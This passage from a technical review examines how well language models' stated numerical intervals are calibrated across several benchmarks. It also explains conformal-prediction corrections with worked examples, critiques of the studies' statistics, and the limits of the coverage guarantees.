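This is exactly where the lower end of an honest interval should be, whatever the value of *β*. Epstein and colleagues prove the result but don't test the remedy on real models. Bahaj and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o-mini, sampling three intervals per question and keeping the lowest and highest ends. Coverage rose from 68% to 76% on general knowledge, from 60% to 71% on medicine and from 18% to 34% on company finance. The intervals must therefore have varied between samples, as the remedy requires. Any randomness in the answers would have had this effect, so the improvement doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

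A slice could arise from the model's own reasoning. To estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, a model has to assume an area for the state and for a coin. Once it has written those numbers down, it may treat them as certain, and its interval then reflects only the remaining uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues measure this by how much the reasoning reduces the entropy of the answer on average. But good reasoning also reduces entropy, because working through a problem provides information. The measure would be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated reasoner, so it can't show overconfidence by itself.

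### More reasoning and more information

Nine of the models in the Zagreb study could be set to reason for longer or shorter before answering. They gave wider intervals at higher effort, but Hobor and colleagues found no significant improvement in coverage or accuracy when they pooled the models' results. Some comparisons between effort levels are distorted because the questions answered at each level were different. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 89% of the questions unanswered because it used up its token allowance, and the few it did answer seem to have been easier.

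Effort helped somewhat more with forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko varied it for four models that had background information on each question but no search tool. The table shows the coverage of the models' 90% intervals.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
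| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Only Opus's gain is clearly larger than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for each figure. The background information may explain why effort had a larger effect here than in the Zagreb study. A model can reason from facts in the prompt, but reasoning can't supply a health statistic that the model never learned.

More information doesn't always improve intervals. In *Predictive Credit*, giving the models a fuller description of an experiment made their intervals 21% wider on average, but coverage was 49.3%, compared with 51.4% for a shorter description, a difference that could be due to chance. In another part of the study, intervals for accuracy widened from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. Extra width does little for coverage if it goes mostly to intervals that already contained the true value, or if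 the estimates get worse at the same time. It helps most where the model's estimates are likely to be wrong.

### Are the wider intervals the worse estimates?

Narrow intervals can still be useful if a model makes them wider where its errors are larger. The rank correlation between interval width and error tests this directly. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Hobor and colleagues report one, so their results show how poor the calibration was but not whether wider intervals went with larger errors.

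Renda and colleagues did calculate this correlation for OpenEstimate, their October 2025 test of full distributions. It has 178 questions about averages in three public datasets, such as the mean weight of American adults with diabetes and a given level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose up to three such conditions at random for each question, so that the answer was unlikely to appear in the models' training text. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B.

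The models' stated uncertainty correlated well with their errors on the health data, but not reliably on the company or salary data. The correlations differed more between datasets than between models. The paper shows them only as colors in a plot, so they are hard to compare with what an ideal estimator would achieve.

The good result on health data may be partly due to scale. The health questions concern 14 different quantities, including weight and cholesterol, while the company questions concern four and the salary questions only one. As with the populations of countries and villages, differences in size alone can produce a correlation. Renda and colleagues mention no correction for this. If they made none, a model with no information about its own reliability could still get a high correlation on the health data, though differences between quantities would not help it on the salary data.

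The weak results on the other two datasets are also uncertain because the datasets are small. Chance alone would move the rank correlation by about 0.15 either way with 43 salary questions and by 0.13 with 61 company questions. These shifts are nearly half the average rank correlation of 0.31 that an ideal estimator achieved in one of Rasmussen and colleagues' simulations.

The models were overconfident on the company and health datasets but underconfident on the salary dataset, a rare exception to the usual overconfidence. In all three datasets, their distributions tended to be too high. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the models' distributions.

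The distributions were still useful when combined with data. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution with new observations, and gives a narrower prior more weight. Renda and colleagues used o4-mini's distributions as priors and combined them with five random records from a dataset. The result was closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone in about 70% of cases in all three datasets. With 30 records, this share fell to 50.4% for the health data, which left no advantage, and rose to 81.6% for the company data.

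*QuantSightBench* is a broader test, with more questions and newer models. Qin and Andriushchenko divided interval width and error by the true value, so that large quantities wouldn't dominate, and plotted one against the other. They found that the two rose together for every model, though much more clearly for some than others. They give no correlation coefficients.

Dividing both by the true value can itself create a positive relationship. Suppose a model gives the interval 80 to 120 for every question, so the width is always 40 and the midpoint is always 100.

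| True value | Width divided by true value | Error divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 3 |

The relative width and the relative error rise together even though the interval never changes. True values above 100 have the opposite but more limited effect, because the relative error can't exceed 1 on that side.

Using the midpoint as the estimate causes a similar problem. A model that is very unsure of a quantity might give an interval from 10 to 1,000 with a median of 100. If the true value is 100, the median is right, but the midpoint of 505 has a relative error of about 4. Wide, lopsided intervals therefore appear to have large errors even when the model's best estimate is good. The models also stated a median, so comparing its logarithmic error with the logarithmic width of the interval would avoid both problems. The plot is encouraging, but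 it doesn't show how much of the relationship is real.

Another result from the same study suggests that the models don't widen their intervals enough on hard questions. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched for news once before answering and about 65% when it searched five times. The models probably searched more when a question was hard. The widths could still be in the right order if they grow with the errors, but more slowly.

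Bahaj and colleagues compared interval lengths between sets of questions. Relative to the size of the answer, intervals were longest for company finance, shorter for medicine and shortest for general knowledge. Coverage improved in the same order. They take this as a sign that the models are somewhat aware of what they don't know. The evidence is weak because there are only three sets, and it doesn't show whether the intervals within a set are in the right order. The company finance questions may also have been recognizably impossible to answer, because they refer to financial reports and the published prompt has no place for one.

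*Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a small experiment posted online in 2026, tested six models on the classification of birds. The models gave the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the number of species in various genera, families and orders. Biologists are still revising some of these groups, so a model should be less certain about them than about the settled ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the disputed groups, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*, and Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated on the settled ones. Each model answered only 54 questions, and the author estimates that telling these two models apart would take more than 3,000. The post doesn't compare the width of each interval with its error.

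Bird classification also makes it possible to check estimates without knowing the true values. A family includes all the species in each of its genera, so a genus can't have more species than its family. The author asked about each group in a separate session, and some of the weaker models' estimates broke this rule. When that happens, at least one estimate must be wrong, but estimates can follow the rule and still be inaccurate, for example if each is half the true number.

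### Adding the same margin to every interval

Conformal prediction corrects intervals by using the model's past errors. It doesn't require access to the model's internal states or any assumption about how its errors are distributed. Epstein and colleagues used a form that widens every interval by the same amount:

1. Collect the model's intervals for *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate how far the true value *y* lies outside the interval from *L* to *U*. The result is negative if the value lies inside:

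$$s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$$

3. Sort these *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, where the brackets mean rounding up:

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

4. Call this score *q*. For each new question, lower the bottom of the interval by *q* and raise the top by *q*.

Suppose the target is 80% coverage and nine questions have known answers, measured in powers of ten. The sorted scores are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, *q* is the eighth score, which is 3. Widening a new interval of 10 to 12 by 3 at each end gives 7 to 15.

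The method works because nothing distinguishes the new question from the nine old ones, so its score would be equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. If it is, it is no larger than *q*, and the widened interval contains the true value. The same argument gives a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1) for any number of questions, and the rounding in step 3 ensures that this is at least 1 − *α*.

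With 500 training questions, the corrected intervals in FermiEval had coverage close to the requested level for every model. They also had better interval scores, so the gain in coverage was worth more than the extra width. The average score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The 54% in the paper's abstract matches GPT-4o-mini alone.)

The corrected intervals can still be too wide to be useful. At 99%, the fifth-largest of the 500 scores sets the margin, so a few very bad estimates determine the width of every interval. The corrected 99% intervals had average scores between 109 and 125, measured in powers of ten. A fixed interval from −20 to 40 has a width of 60 and contains the vast majority of the answers. Its score would be higher than 60 because the remaining answers add penalties, and some may lie far outside the interval. Without knowing that score, it isn't clear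 that the corrected 99% intervals are more informative than giving the same interval for every question.

### Scaling every interval by the same factor

A fixed margin makes little sense when the questions have different units. Moving each end of an interval out by 3 is a large change for a percentage but a negligible one for a salary in dollars. FermiEval avoids this problem because its answers are powers of ten, so a margin of 3 divides the lower end by 1,000 and multiplies the upper end by 1,000, whatever the unit. The Zagreb questions mix percentages with salaries, so Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the stated width.

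They divided each error by the width of the interval the model had given. If *ŷ* is the model's estimate, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{u_i - l_i}$$

They then sorted the scores and chose one by the same rule as before. If that score is *q̂*, the corrected interval extends *q̂* times the stated width on each side of the estimate. For example, if a model estimates 50 with an interval from 45 to 55 and *q̂* is 2, the corrected interval runs from 30 to 70.

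By Hobor and colleagues' formula, the corrected interval is 2*q̂* times as wide as the original, since it extends *q̂* widths in each direction. They found that *q̂* was typically between 2 and 5, so the intervals had to be 4 to 10 times as wide, not two to five times as they concluded. The larger figures fit the low coverage better. With normally distributed errors, raising coverage from 44% to 95% requires intervals 3.4 times as wide, and raising it from 9% to 95% requires intervals 17 times as wide.

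After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and dataset. But the researchers calculated *q̂* separately for each combination, using only 30% of its answers, which is at most 30 answers. With 30 answers, the rule selects the score at position ⌈0.95 × 31⌉ = 30, which is the largest, so one bad estimate sets the width of every interval for that combination.

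The paper recommends at least 15 answers per group, but that is too few for a 95% guarantee. With 15 answers, the rule selects position ⌈0.95 × 16⌉ = 16, which doesn't exist. Using the largest score instead guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%. The smallest number that works is 19, since 0.95 × 20 = 19.

### When scaling is better

Suppose a model gives two intervals with widths of 10 and 40. Adding a margin of 15 to each end produces widths of 40 and 70. Scaling both by a factor of four produces 40 and 160. The second interval stays wider under both corrections, so neither changes the ranking. But scaling keeps the second interval four times as wide as the first, while the margin reduces that ratio to 1.75.

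Which correction is better depends on whether the stated widths predict the size of the errors. Suppose half of a model's intervals have a width of 10 and half a width of 40, and the target is 90% coverage overall. In the first case, the errors are proportional to the widths, with standard deviations of 10 and 40. In the second, the errors are unrelated to the widths, and the standard deviation is 25 in both groups. The table gives the results for normally distributed errors and a very large set of known answers.

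| Errors | Correction | Corrected widths | Coverage, narrow and wide group | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to width | same margin | 73 and 103 | 100% and 80% | 88 |
| In proportion to width | scaling | 33 and 132 | 90% and 90% | 82 |
| Unrelated to width | same margin | 71 and 101 | 84% and 96% | 86 |
| Unrelated to width | scaling | 64 and 256 | 80% and 100% | 160 |

Scaling gives both groups the right coverage when the widths are informative, with slightly narrower intervals on average than a margin gives. If the widths are uninformative, scaling makes the intervals almost twice as wide as a margin would, because a factor large enough to fix the intervals that happened to be narrow stretches the wide ones far beyond what they need.

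All four rows have 90% coverage overall, so reaching the target doesn't show that the stated widths were any good. The near-perfect coverage after correction in both FermiEval and the Zagreb study is therefore no evidence that the models' stated widths indicate which estimates are uncertain. A simple test would be to apply both corrections to the same answers and compare the interval scores, provided that the answers share a unit or are on a logarithmic scale, but neither study did this.

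### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the known and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Both studies satisfy this because each splits one set of questions at random. A correction learned from Science Olympiad questions has no guarantee on forecasts of company revenue, and one learned from last year's forecasts may fail after a financial crisis. Changing the model or the prompt also means that the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable.

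Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee is for 90% coverage on average over questions, not a 90% chance that each interval contains the truth. Coverage can be 80% in one identifiable group and 100% in another, as in the table above. In *QuantSightBench*, coverage was much lower for large quantities. If a correction brought overall coverage to 90% without removing that difference, intervals would still miss the truth more than 10% of the time for users who asked only about large quantities.

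The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of known answers, so coverage from one small set can fall below it. With 30 known answers and the largest score as *q̂*, coverage averages 30/31, or about 97%. But in one set out of ten, the long-run coverage would be below 93%, because the set happened to include no very large errors.

Correcting each group of questions separately, as Hobor and colleagues did with their four datasets, gives each group its own guarantee. It also requires at least 19 known answers per group at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level.
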